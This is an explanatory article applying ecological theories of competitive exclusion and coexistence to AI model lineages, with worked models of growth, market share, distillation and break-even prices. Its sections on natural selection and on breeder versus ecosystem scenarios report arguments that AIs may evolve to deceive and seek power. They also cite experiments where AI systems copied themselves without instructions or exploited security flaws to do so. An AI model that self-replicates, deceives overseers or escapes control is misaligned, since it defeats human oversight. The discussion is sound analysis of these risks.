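# Competitive exclusion and coexistence among AI lineages

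## What does it mean for AI lineages to compete and coexist?

When several species depend on the same scarce resource in the same way, the best competitor tends to displace the rest. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, and when several species persist together, they call it coexistence. Both ideas apply, with some adjustment, to artificial intelligence. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and computers can then copy and run the model as often as the hardware allows. Companies usually build new models from older ones, so most models belong to a lineage, in which later models inherit weights, data or methods from earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude models form one lineage and OpenAI's GPT models another. Lineages compete for chips, money and users, much as species compete for food and space. We don't yet know whether many lineages will last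 or one will displace the others.

A lineage can continue after any of its models is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on November 30, 2026, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. This ended one model version (a fixed set of weights released under one name), but the Claude lineage continued. Who holds power is a separate question, because one company can own several lineages and many independent users can run the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

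The question matters partly for political reasons. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. A multipolar world has several independent powers. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A good one could stop arms races and steer evolution away from bad outcomes by changing which traits succeed. But if a singleton went bad, the whole civilization would go bad with it, and there would be no rival state to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

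If one AI lineage displaced all the others, whoever controlled it might be well placed to become a singleton. But many lineages could also flourish under a singleton, because a singleton, as Bostrom describes it, can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals.

### How an AI population grows and shrinks

A lineage's population consists of the running copies of its models, called instances. The quickest way to enlarge it is to start more instances, which an operator with idle chips can do almost immediately because the weights already exist. A company can also deploy copies in new places, such as a partner's cloud service. Training a successor takes longer. According to *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), developers can produce a descendant by starting from a saved copy of the parent, fine-tuning the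 parent (training it further on narrower material), distilling it (training a new model to imitate it) or retraining with a different design, data or objective. Whether these processes amount to natural selection in Darwin's sense is a separate dispute.

Populations also lose members. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a rather special case, AI agents that break into computers in order to launch more agents, but their bookkeeping works for any AI population. New instances are additions. Losses occur when instances use up their compute budgets, lose access to resources, or get detected and shut down. For a commercial lineage the usual losses are duller: customers leave, and the operator gives the chips to something else. Suppose each running instance leads on average to b new ones a week, while a fraction d of the running instances stops. The population N then changes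 at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d) N

and the difference b − d is the lineage's fitness. A lineage of 1,000 instances that gains 5 percent a week and loses 3 percent has a fitness of 2 percent a week, and will have about 2,800 instances after a year. Fitness in this sense always refers to particular conditions. A cheaper rival or a rise in the price of electricity can change it overnight, and a high score on a capability test adds nothing to it unless the score brings in more instances.

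In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI instances that earn revenue and attention, which finance further instances. They define an instance's yield as the number of new instances it can finance in a normal cycle of training and deployment, which they say lasts three months to a year. They also stress that losses can happen all at once, because instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can affect all of them.

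There is more than one way to measure a lineage's population. Lo and Zhao define an instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a copy of a much larger model counts as several instances. Crawley and Tanaka count active systems. The choice can change which lineage ranks first, since a lineage of small models may have most of the running copies but little of the compute. Under either definition, unused weights on a disk don't add to the population.

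### What lineages compete for

Lo and Zhao name compute, capital and attention as the objects of competition, but these need not all be scarce at the same time. A resource is limiting only if its scarcity holds back growth. Water is not limiting for plants in a swamp, for example, so they do not compete for it.

The resource that limits AI lineages is not obvious. Anthropic says that it retires old models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", and that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. This is direct evidence that compute is scarce, but it comes from one company and concerns competition within a lineage at least as much as competition between lineages.

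Forecasts of the number of digital minds (AI systems with subjective experience) bear on the same question over a longer period. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) projects enough computing capacity to meet consumer demand in most cases, which would leave demand as the limit. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, ties the initial number to the ratio of the compute needed to train a digital mind to the compute needed to run one, and suggests that capital may limit growth later. For example, a cluster of chips that spends 10^26 operations training a model over 100 days performs about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. If one instance needs 10^15 operations a second, a figure that *Futures with Digital Minds* uses for the human brain, the same cluster can run nearly 12,000 instances as soon as training ends, assuming it runs models as efficiently as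 it trains them.

Whether AI lineages can coexist depends partly on whether they are short of compute or customers. Most AI chips can run most models with some work, so lineages that are short of compute compete for much the same supply. Customers are more varied, so a lineage that suits translators may take hardly any sales from one that suits programmers.

Ecologists would say that these two lineages occupy different niches. In *Re-revisiting the Niche Concept*, Leibold and Frans trace the two halves of a niche to two early ecologists. Joseph Grinnell studied how the environment determines where a species can live, and Charles Elton studied what a species does to its environment. An AI lineage might need fast chips and customers who pay for code. Its effects might include a shortage of those chips, a lower price for coding work and a mass of published output on which rivals can train. Two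 lineages can have nearly the same needs but different effects.

### Shares and the effective number

A lineage's population share is its fraction of some total, usually running instances, revenue or tokens served (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). Its share can differ depending on which total is used. A share rises only when the lineage grows faster than the average of all lineages, so a lineage can grow every week and still lose share.

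An AI model can lose most of its market share while its revenue falls only slightly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. The median frontier version, one in the top tenth for capability when it appeared, lost 96 percent of its revenue share within a year. Yet among the frontier versions still on sale at that point, the median version's revenue was only 8 percent lower, because the market's revenue had grown about twelvefold. Buyers on OpenRouter probably switch more readily than large companies with negotiated contracts, so share may fall more slowly elsewhere.

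To describe a whole market, a plain count of lineages is a poor guide, because a lineage with a handful of users counts as much as the market leader. The effective number corrects for this. Square each share, add up the squares and divide one by the sum. For four lineages with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

Four equal lineages would have an effective number of 4. If one lineage had 97 percent and three had 1 percent each, a near-monopoly, the effective number would be about 1.06. The same formula works for owners. If one company owned the two largest lineages in the first example, the market would have 3.3 effective lineages but only 1.9 effective owners.

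### Lasting together, or only seeming to

An effective number of 3.3 describes a market on one day. It is not evidence that the market will look similar in ten years, because lineages can share a market for different reasons.

Under stable coexistence, each lineage tends to recover when it becomes rare. This requires negative frequency dependence, meaning that a lineage's fitness falls as its share rises. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) explain in *A niche for neutrality* that this happens when members of a species hold each other back more than they hold back other species. An AI lineage might behave this way if it first wins the customers it suits best and can then expand only by selling to people who would prefer a rival. Frequency dependence can also be positive, so that a lineage benefits from being common, as when a large user base attracts makers of compatible tools.

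Slow exclusion can look just like stable coexistence for years. Imagine lineages A and B, each with half of all running instances. In one market, B's fitness is always one percentage point a week below A's. In another, B's fitness minus A's is 0.05 × (0.3 − p) per week, where p is B's share. B therefore trails by the same one point at the start, but the handicap shrinks as B becomes rarer and disappears when its share reaches 30 percent. B's share of running instances then develops as follows:

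| Time | Constant handicap | Handicap that shrinks with B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 37% | 41% |
| 4 years | 11% | 32% |
| 8 years | 2% | 30% |

After one year the two markets differ by only a few percentage points, which noise could easily hide. It becomes clear only later that B is heading for extinction in one market and has stabilized in the other. Commercial competition between chatbots is about four years old, and conditions have never stayed fixed for anywhere near that long, so the presence of several lineages today is weak evidence of stable coexistence. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Quantifying Ecological Coexistence*, class such long declines as transient states and note that species can live side by side in them for ecologically meaningful periods.

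Lineages can also coexist for a time by chance. If A and B had exactly equal fitness at every share, their shares would change only through accidents, such as a lost contract or a badly timed outage. Ecologists call this drift. Adler and colleagues describe such coexistence as inherently unstable because nothing helps a dwindling species recover, so random births and deaths, or any slight difference in fitness, eventually eliminate one of the two. They expect drift to matter in large communities only when fitness is nearly equal and frequency dependence is very weak.

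### Does a lineage grow when it is rare?

Instead of waiting years to see whether competitors coexist, ecologists can make one rare and see whether it recovers. Chesson, in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, measures stable coexistence by the long-term rate at which species recover from low density. Grainger, Levine and Gilbert (2019), in *The Invasion Criterion*, require that every species increase when it is rare. The test measures the invasion growth rate, which is the average growth rate of a rare competitor while the established ones are at their steady state.

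In the example, suppose B starts with 1 percent of running instances. From the first week, its share falls in the market with the constant handicap, reaching 0.6 percent after a year, and rises in the other, reaching 2.1 percent. For the two lineages to coexist, A must also grow when it is rare, and it does in both markets. So A excludes B in the first market, and the two coexist in the second. Under pure drift, a rare lineage would on average neither gain nor lose share.

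The test has limits, and several of them are awkward for AI:

- It assumes that the established competitors have settled down. AI developers release new models all the time, so a result holds for current conditions and may expire with the next release.
- With more than two competitors, Clark and colleagues warn, growth from rarity does not by itself guarantee coexistence. One newcomer's success may eliminate a third party, or the competitors may chase each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.
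- Some populations grow only above a minimum size, a pattern known as a strong Allee effect. If every model that a company serves carries a fixed cost, as Anthropic's account of its own costs suggests, a version with few users may lose money while the same version with many users pays its way. Such a lineage fails the test and can still last for a long time once it is common.
- New models are rare by definition, but their early growth is a poor measurement. Zhang and colleagues treat a version's first weeks as a launch ramp, during which developers are still building it into their products, and measure its decline only from the fourth week.

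Rarity is also less dangerous for a model than for an animal. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Even after a version is retired and has no copies running on its platforms, Anthropic could restart it if conditions became favorable, whereas an extinct species cannot return unaided.

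## What is an AI lineage, and what selects among lineages?

To calculate a lineage's share or growth rate, one has to decide which models belong to it. Descent usually settles this for animals, which get their genes from one or two parents. But an AI model can get its weights from one model, its behavior from another and its training data from dozens more, so its ancestry can be ambiguous.

### What descendants inherit

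Developers have five common ways to make a new model from an old one:

| Method | What the developer does | What the new model inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the parent further on new material | All the parent's weights, slightly changed |
| Quantization | Rounds the parent's weights so that they take up less memory | The same weights at lower precision |
| Adapter | Freezes the parent and trains a small set of extra weights | The whole parent, since an adapter does nothing alone |
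| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, often by averaging | A blend of the parents' weights |
| Distillation | Trains a model on another model's outputs | Behavior, but no weights |

Quantization mainly makes a model cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so each copy needs fewer chips but loses some accuracy. Adapters save on training and storage. If the parent has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter can modify the whole matrix by adding the product of two smaller ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The smaller matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1 percent of the 16.8 million in the original.

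Merging by averaging works only if matching weights have similar functions in both parents, which usually requires the parents to descend from the same base model. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so it works between models of completely different designs, and a company can distill a rival's closed model without seeing its weights.

Some traits pass through outputs only between closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same base model, on those sequences, and it came to prefer owls too. The trait generally did not pass when the teacher and student had different base models.

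A little algebra shows why a common base matters. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any given inputs, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any material, even lists of numbers, tends to pull the student toward the teacher's weights. If the two models have different bases, the difference between their weights has no particular connection to the trait, and the argument fails.

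### Four criteria for belonging to a lineage

Imagine that a company called Ash downloads an open-weight base model from Cedar and fine-tunes it on thousands of answers from Birch's closed model. Ash then averages the result with a medical model that Cedar had made from the same base, and sells the product as Ash-1. The lineage of Ash-1 depends on the criterion:

- **Shared weights:** Cedar's lineage. Both of the models that Ash averaged started from Cedar's base.
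- **Shared training data:** partly Cedar's and partly Birch's. This criterion is hard to apply, because developers rarely publish their data, and it risks putting nearly all language models in one lineage, since they train on much the same web pages.
- **Similar behavior:** perhaps Birch's for everyday questions and Cedar's for medical ones. The answer depends on the choice of tests, and unrelated models may behave alike because their developers had similar aims.
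- **Same developer:** Ash's own. This is the easiest criterion to apply, and it matches how companies report revenue, but it ignores the fact that Ash made neither the base nor the answers.

The choice of definition can change how many lineages a market appears to have. Suppose Birch's model has 40 percent of revenue, Cedar's models have 30 percent and Ash-1 has 30 percent. The effective number of lineages is 2.9 by developer. It falls to 1.9 by weights, because Ash-1 counts toward Cedar's share, and to 1.7 by behavior if Ash-1 counts toward Birch's.

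The best criterion for defining a lineage depends on the purpose. Shared weights matter most when the concern is a hidden flaw that could disable many models at once, and similar behavior matters most when the concern is competition for customers. The developer matters when the concern is power. Under a broad definition, in which models can inherit weights, data or methods, Ash-1 belongs to both Cedar's and Birch's lineages. Anyone adding up the lineages' shares then has to use a narrower definition or divide Ash-1 between the two to avoid counting it twice.

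### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and can record which model they started from. Some families were large, and some lines ran to nearly 40 generations. The smaller family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. Its base model had eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had descendants.

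To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is a short text that lists details such as the model's license, languages and task. They converted each text into a list of term frequencies, weighted rare terms more heavily, and scored how closely two lists matched. They limited this analysis to fine-tuning so that each model had at most one parent. Because a parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, they sampled pairs instead of comparing them all.

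Laufer and colleagues found that models from one family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10 at random, each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but two children share only about 81 with each other. If all the children instead make the same 10 changes, they still share 90 with the parent but all 100 with each other. The researchers concluded that mutations are fast and directed.

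About 15 percent of fine-tuned models had a different license from their parent, mostly a more permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's license. Fine-tuned models also tended to support fewer languages than their parents but keep English. Laufer and colleagues suggest that demand for openness and for English-language products drives these trends.

Part of the resemblance between siblings may come from how their documentation is produced. A fine-tuned model's metadata can name its parent, which siblings share by definition, and many developers fill in their documentation with the same software. The general pattern also appeared in the longer descriptions that accompany models, but those have the same weakness, and neither kind of text shows whether siblings behave alike.

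The trees also depend on what developers chose to record. Laufer and colleagues note that two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model count as separate families because neither lists the other as a parent. They would be closely related under the same-developer criterion.

### Detecting undeclared descent

Developers sometimes have reasons to hide or invent a model's ancestry. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model and a fraudster who falsely claims that another developer's model descends from their own. Owners can embed a watermark in a model's weights, but later fine-tuning may damage it. They can also look for unusual inputs that draw the same response from two models, but fine-tuning can change those responses too.

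To test whether one model descends from another, Shang and colleagues subtract the alleged child's weights from the alleged parent's and add the result to the weights with which the parent began its training. This produces a third model, which represents what fine-tuning changed. If the descent is real, the parent's knowledge should equal the knowledge the child retained plus the knowledge in the third model. They check this by giving all three models the same test inputs and comparing the responses. The method reliably identified descent among image classifiers, image generators and language models, even after attempts to disguise it.

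However, the method requires access to both models' weights, which a company may release only under a court order. It also detects only descent through weights. If a developer distills a rival's model into one with a different base, the new model inherits no weights from the rival's. Investigators would have to rely on similar behavior, which is weaker evidence because two models can learn the same things from the same public text.

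### Advantages that cross between lineages

Bacteria can acquire genes from other bacteria as well as from the parent cell. A strain that evolves resistance to an antibiotic may therefore fail to displace its competitors, because they can acquire the resistance gene and survive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this to companies borrowing ideas from each other's products, and expect especially heavy borrowing when companies publish their models. Distillation resembles gene transfer between distant species, because it can work between models with unrelated designs. Merging is more like the exchange of matching stretches of DNA, which works best between close relatives.

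Such transfers can erase an advantage before it eliminates anyone. Suppose lineages A and B start with equal populations, and A's fitness is 2 percentage points a week higher. Without copying, A has 74 percent of the combined population after a year and 98 percent after four. Now suppose B's developer distills A's model and closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each week. After t weeks the gap is

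0.02 × e^(−0.05t)

and the gaps add up, over all time, to 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. A's population therefore never exceeds e^0.4, or about 1.5, times B's, and A's share levels off at 60 percent.

B survives in this example, but the coexistence is not stable. Nothing would restore B's share after a further setback, because copying has made the two lineages equal without giving the rarer one an advantage. B also survives only if A stops improving. If A's developer keeps adding improvements worth 0.05 percentage points a week, the gap settles at one percentage point and A eventually displaces B. Distillation also cannot copy an advantage in chips, customers or electricity prices.

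Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective as lineages become tangled in this way. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* treats transfer between lineages as mostly harmless to evolutionary models, because it speeds up the search for good designs without changing which designs are good. These views are compatible, because heavy copying lets a useful trait spread quickly but makes the fate of particular lineages depend less on which had it first. If merging became common enough, Laufer and colleagues suggest, nearly every model on Hugging Face might belong to a single connected family, and counting lineages by shared weights would no longer make much sense.

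### Does natural selection apply to AI?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must inherit some of these differences. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to languages, products or software.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers retain and copy some of their features. He predicted that competition would favor selfish AIs that deceive people and seek power, because natural selection usually favors selfishness. Altruism can evolve among relatives or among individuals that can return favors, but he doubted that these exceptions would protect humans from AIs far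 more capable than they are.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's prediction. They argue that he starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which includes deliberate breeding, and draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI meets that standard too, because people decide which models to develop and release. OpenAI developed GPT-5, for example, and it did not emerge from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

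Market competition complicates this reply, since rival companies can together produce a result none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that the result depends on what buyers and regulators reward. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has a wider range of uses and is harder to understand. They also stress that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems for lethality as people have bred dogs to fight. And if AIs escaped human control and competed to reproduce over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect roughly what Hendrycks does.

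### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper (abstract on The Living Library). In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The paper cites decades of experiments with digital organisms in which selfish replication led to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. Boudry recognized the distinction as close to his and Friederich's own in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

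The two sides disagree about how easily AI breeding could give rise to an ecosystem. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release about the April paper, gives two reasons for concern. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape. Imperfect control over reproduction also favors whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

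In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders of complex AI must judge it by its behavior, and so may miss rare failures. For example, if a model fails catastrophically in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, but a million runs in use would produce about 100. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to do so.

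As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, evolution requires more than copying, since descendants must also vary and pass on their differences. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation. The setting supplies the computing, training and sampling, much as a host cell supplies machinery to a virus. But a lineage stops evolving if it comes to copy itself perfectly. These results make an ecosystem scenario more plausible, but they do not show that such a population could find enough compute to sustain itself outside a laboratory.

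Boudry and Friederich think that Darwinian deception would have to build up over many generations, during which developers could select against it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception could also emerge from training and then help an AI gain the ability to replicate. In that case, evolution would begin only after the AI escaped, so it would not have caused the escape. The likelihood of an escape therefore depends mainly on AI capabilities and security, and ecological theory is of little help in estimating it.

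### Lineages as units of selection

*Task Ecologies* treats a training run as development, comparable to the growth of one organism, even though training resembles selection in keeping changes that reduce a model's errors. Selection happens between trained models, when developers decide which to copy, fine-tune, distill or abandon. Model lineages form a Darwinian population if descendants inherit much of their parents' structure, inherited changes make lineages differ, and better performance in use makes a lineage more likely to have descendants.

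The mathematical version adds stronger assumptions. Developers choose parents in proportion to fitness, fitness does not depend on how common a lineage is, and descendants copy their parents with occasional changes. Consider accurate models with fitness 1.1 and sloppy ones with fitness 0.9, where fitness is now the relative number of descendants per generation, and suppose 2 percent of descendants switch type. If x is the share of accurate models, their share in the next generation is

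x′ = [0.98 × 1.1x + 0.02 × 0.9(1 − x)] / [1.1x + 0.9(1 − x)]

The accurate type's share, x, rises from 50 percent and settles at 90 percent. The sloppy type persists at 10 percent only because accurate parents keep having sloppy descendants. If descendants stopped switching types, the sloppy type would disappear.

The model is poorly suited to studying coexistence because stable coexistence requires a lineage's fitness to fall as it becomes common, and the model assumes this doesn't happen. It can show how selection improves a population, but its prediction that the best type displaces the others is built into its assumptions. *Task Ecologies* says that strong frequency dependence, rapid changes in conditions, and interventions that change what developers select for would all break the model. In an experiment with tiny language models, selection weakly but persistently reduced the population's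 average error. *Task Ecologies* considers the model's assumptions more plausible in such experiments than in commercial markets.

Lineages can also adapt without replacing one another. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare selection among fixed behaviors, which they call Darwinian, with Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on what they learn. In their model, each generation meets one of two conditions, and individuals prepared for the wrong one leave no descendants. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members prepared for each condition equals that condition's probability.

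Suppose the probabilities are 80 and 20 percent, and an established lineage divides its members equally. Compared with a perfectly matched lineage, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is lower by

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

If the matched lineage starts with 1 percent of the population, it typically needs about 24 generations to reach half. If it starts with one individual in a million, it needs about 72. But if the established lineage learns, closing half of its distance from the ideal division each generation, its handicap falls below 0.005 after three generations. A matched lineage that starts at 1 percent then never exceeds about 2.4 percent, even if the likelier condition comes up every time. The population adapts almost completely while the lineages' shares hardly change.

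Lo and Zhao also consider agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. This is faster still when learning works well enough. But if the agents judge variants by the wrong standard, more search leads them to the wrong behavior sooner, even as their measured performance improves. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

### What each scenario implies for ecological models

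Commercial AI is currently a breeder scenario with many breeders. Competitive exclusion doesn't require selection to be blind. Farmers choose their wheat deliberately, and one variety can still displace the rest if most farmers prefer it. But fitness then summarizes the decisions of buyers and developers, who can look ahead, change their minds or subsidize a failing product. If an owner adds u instances a week regardless of demand, the growth equation becomes

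dN/dt = (b − d) N + u

Suppose a lineage would shrink by 1 percent a week on its own, but its owner adds 10 instances a week. Its population settles at 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 instances for as long as the owner keeps paying. An ecological model that left out the owner's additions, u, would wrongly predict extinction. Such models should therefore work best where many buyers choose independently and no owner can afford large losses for long. If one authority controlled all reproduction, the number of surviving lineages would depend largely on its policy.

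In an ecosystem scenario, no owner would supply u, so instances would have to obtain their own compute, and models of competition, predation and parasitism would apply more literally. The models might also go out of date faster, because b and d would evolve while the lineages competed, perhaps before either lineage displaced the other.

A real population could fall between the two scenarios. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) finds the distinction useful but calls for measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls on its replication. One possible measure is the fraction of new instances that start without a human decision. Ecologists could use the same fraction to judge how much of a lineage's growth depends on its owner's choices.

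## When does the cheapest lineage displace all the others?

Two species that eat the same food might share it indefinitely, or one might starve the other out. To find out which happens, the biologist Gause put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 *Paramecium caudatum*, both single-celled, into small tubes of salt water (*The Struggle for Existence*, 1934). Every day he added a fixed ration of bacteria as food and removed a tenth of the population.

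On a small ration, *P. aurelia* alone levelled off at 105 units of biomass and *P. caudatum* alone at 64. In a shared tube, both grew for about five days, to 65 and 25 units respectively. A unit of *P. caudatum* eats 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 65 + 1.64 × 25 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, which was the whole ration. After that, neither species could gain except at the other's expense. Each day both lost a tenth of their number, but *P. aurelia* grew back faster, and *P. caudatum* eventually disappeared.

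The winner depended on the conditions. In later experiments, Gause stopped using a food bacterium whose waste products had inhibited *P. caudatum*. *P. caudatum* then multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but tolerated waste less well, so either species could have the advantage. *P. caudatum* could also coexist with a third species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of this work, *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast, while the other two fed mainly on floating bacteria.

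### Hardin's principle

The ecologist Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, put the general rule in four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." One population will eventually displace another under three conditions:

- The two do not interbreed, and they live in exactly the same way.
- They live in the same place.
- One multiplies at least slightly faster than the other.

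Hardin thought the last condition always holds in practice, because no two real processes are exactly equal. AI lineages may not meet the first condition, since merging and distillation let them exchange traits.

A small edge is enough because it compounds. If A's fitness exceeds B's by s, the ratio of their populations grows as e^(st). Starting from equal shares, A reaches 99 percent when e^(st) = 99, so

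t = ln 99 / s ≈ 4.6 / s

With an edge of 1 percent a day, a lineage takes about 460 days to go from an equal share to 99 percent. Hardin imagined a bank that pays one depositor 2 percent interest and another 2.01 percent, and takes money from both in proportion to their balances whenever the total reaches two million dollars. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has everything. But if the interest is annual and the balances start equal, that depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the money. Hardin was thinking of geological time. In a market where new models appear every few months, an edge that small would almost certainly vanish or reverse first.

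Hardin also conceded that nobody can test the principle by itself. If two apparently identical species coexist, a believer concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory. A reply in *Science*, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), found little justification for the principle as usually stated and warned that a trite maxim might lead people to neglect important evidence. Savile's *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) pointed out that related arctic plants with extremely similar needs often grow side by side, because the harsh environment overrides competition.

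### Predicting the winner from what it needs

Ecologists can avoid the circular reasoning by measuring each species' needs while it lives alone and then predicting which will win. David Tilman's R* rule does this for a single limiting resource. Let R be the amount of the resource still available, μ a species' maximum growth rate, m its loss rate, and K the amount of resource at which it grows at half its maximum rate. Its population N then changes at the rate

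dN/dt = N [μR / (K + R) − m]

The population holds steady when the bracket is zero, which means μR = m(K + R). Solving for R gives

R* = mK / (μ − m)

A species grows when the resource is above its R* and shrinks when the resource is below it. The species with the lowest R* can therefore keep growing after its rivals have stopped, and it reduces the resource to a level where they die out. The species that grows fastest does not always win, because R* also depends on K and m.

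*Asterionella* and *Synedra* are diatoms, algae that need silicate for their glassy shells. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981) reports growing each alone at several temperatures to measure its μ and K. The simplified formula above, with an assumed loss rate of 10 percent a day, gives these values of R* in micromoles of silicate per liter:

| | 13°C | 24°C |
|---|---|---|
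| *Asterionella* | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| *Synedra* | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The full model, which also includes a minimum silicate level, predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above. Both predictions came true in mixed cultures. At 20°C, the two species' measured needs did not differ significantly, yet *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. Differences too small to measure may have decided that outcome, as Hardin would have expected.

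### From R* to the break-even price

In a market with limited demand, price plays roughly the role that silicate plays for diatoms. Each additional unit of work offered lowers the price, just as each additional diatom uses up silicate. A lineage's R* is its break-even price, the lowest price per unit of work at which it earns enough to maintain its population. The lineage with the lowest break-even price can keep expanding until the price falls below its rivals' break-even prices.

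Suppose three lineages do equally good work and have break-even prices of $2.00, $1.60 and $1.50. Each grows by 1 percent a week for every 10 cents by which the price exceeds its break-even price, and shrinks at the same rate when the price is lower. The price stays close to the average break-even price, weighted by capacity, because total capacity grows when the price is above that average and shrinks when it is below. If the lineages start with equal capacity, their shares develop as follows:

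| Time | $2.00 lineage | $1.60 lineage | $1.50 lineage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | $1.70 |
| 1 year | 4% | 36% | 60% | $1.56 |
| 4 years | 0% | 11% | 89% | $1.51 |
| 9 years | 0% | 1% | 99% | $1.50 |

The $1.60 lineage gains share in the first year, while the $2.00 lineage is collapsing. But the $1.50 lineage later displaces the $1.60 lineage.

Unlike diatoms, lineages also have owners who can set prices strategically. Hardin quotes the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that if two merchants sell identical products, the one who cuts the price takes all the business. The owner of the cheapest lineage could charge $1.59 and make a profit of 9 cents a unit. It could raise the price further once its rivals had left, but they would return if they had kept their weights and could rent chips quickly. Hardin adds that a competitor that doubts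 it will win may form a cartel or sell a slightly different product.

Quality changes the ranking. Suppose the $2.00 lineage completes 95 percent of tasks, the $1.60 lineage 80 percent and the $1.50 lineage 70 percent, and buyers repeat failed tasks until they succeed. Dividing each price by the success rate gives the cost of a completed task:

| Cost to the buyer of each failure | $2.00 lineage | $1.60 lineage | $1.50 lineage |
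|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the price | $2.11 | $2.00 | $2.14 |
| An extra $1 | $2.16 | $2.25 | $2.57 |

The $1.60 lineage wins if failures are harmless, but the $2.00 lineage wins if each failure does $1 of damage. So "cheapest" must mean cheapest for a given result. One lineage still displaces the rest if failures harm all buyers equally, but if they harm some buyers more than others, two lineages may each keep the buyers they suit best, depending on how much their niches overlap.

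### Two limiting resources

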